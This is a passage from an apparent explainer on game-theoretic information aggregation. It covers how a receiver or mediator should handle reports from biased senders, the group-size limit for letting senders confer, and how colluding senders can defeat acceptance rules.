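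If the jurors' bias is milder, so that they lose 0.4 instead of 0.1 from convicting an innocent defendant, they would themselves acquit when none of them saw a sign of guilt. The judge then does best to convict whenever two or three report guilt, and 27 per cent of the time when only one does. These extra convictions are concessions to the jurors that make punishments at the top unnecessary, and the judge's payoff rises to 0.21.

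According to Best and colleagues, Kattwinkel and Winter also found that the senders' preferred rule can be the best one when the bias is small. This holds for a committee of fixed size but not for a large group that divides its information.

### Letting a few senders confer

Best, Quigley and colleagues (2025) proved in *Divide or Confer*, an earlier version of the same paper, that the senders' preferred rule is the receiver's best honest rule if the group is small enough for its bias. When signals are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and $r=0$, this holds if and only if $N\le 1/b^2$. The limit is therefore four senders for a bias of 0.5, 25 for 0.2, and 100 for 0.1.

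With such a group, the receiver does not need a mediator. She can let the senders talk in private and send her one joint recommendation. The paper compares this to a chief executive collecting division managers' views before speaking to the board. It adds that senders can sometimes reach their preferred outcome even when the receiver overhears their conversation.

The limit depends on the size of the group because rejecting some reports forces the mediator to reject others. To help the receiver, he has to reject some reports that the senders want accepted. He might start with cases in which every sender's signal is just high enough for the group to want acceptance. A sender in such a case could avoid rejection by reporting a slightly higher signal, so the mediator must also reject some slightly higher reports, though less often, and then some above those. These rejections eventually include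 cases where the receiver wants acceptance too. In a large group, the total of the signals rises quickly from one step to the next because all the senders' signals rise together. A sender who lies then has more to lose at each step, so less and less frequent rejection is enough to deter him. In a small group, the frequency of rejection falls slowly, and the rejections hurt the receiver more than they help her.

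Above the limit, the receiver does better if the senders cannot confer. Senders who coordinated their reports could defeat the middle-range rule by keeping the reported total below the upper cutoff. In the case with $b=1$, they would report a total between −0.51 and 1.96 whenever the true total was above −1, and the receiver's payoff would fall from 0.29 back to 0.24. The 2025 paper suggests that online platforms could use such a rule, since they control how their users share information. It compares Amazon's removal of suspected fake reviews to a rule that deletes some of the five-star reviews whenever there are too many. But a seller who writes all the fake reviews himself can stop just short of the number that looks suspicious without conferring with anyone.

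Senders may be able to get around the rule even if they never talk to each other. In the example with two senders and three signals, if one sender always reports −1 and the other always reports 1, whatever they have seen, the best rule recommends acceptance every time. Neither sender can gain by reporting anything else, and each expects a payoff of 3, compared with 1.44 under honest reporting. The receiver learns nothing, and since acceptance is worth 0 to her on average, she has no reason to disobey.
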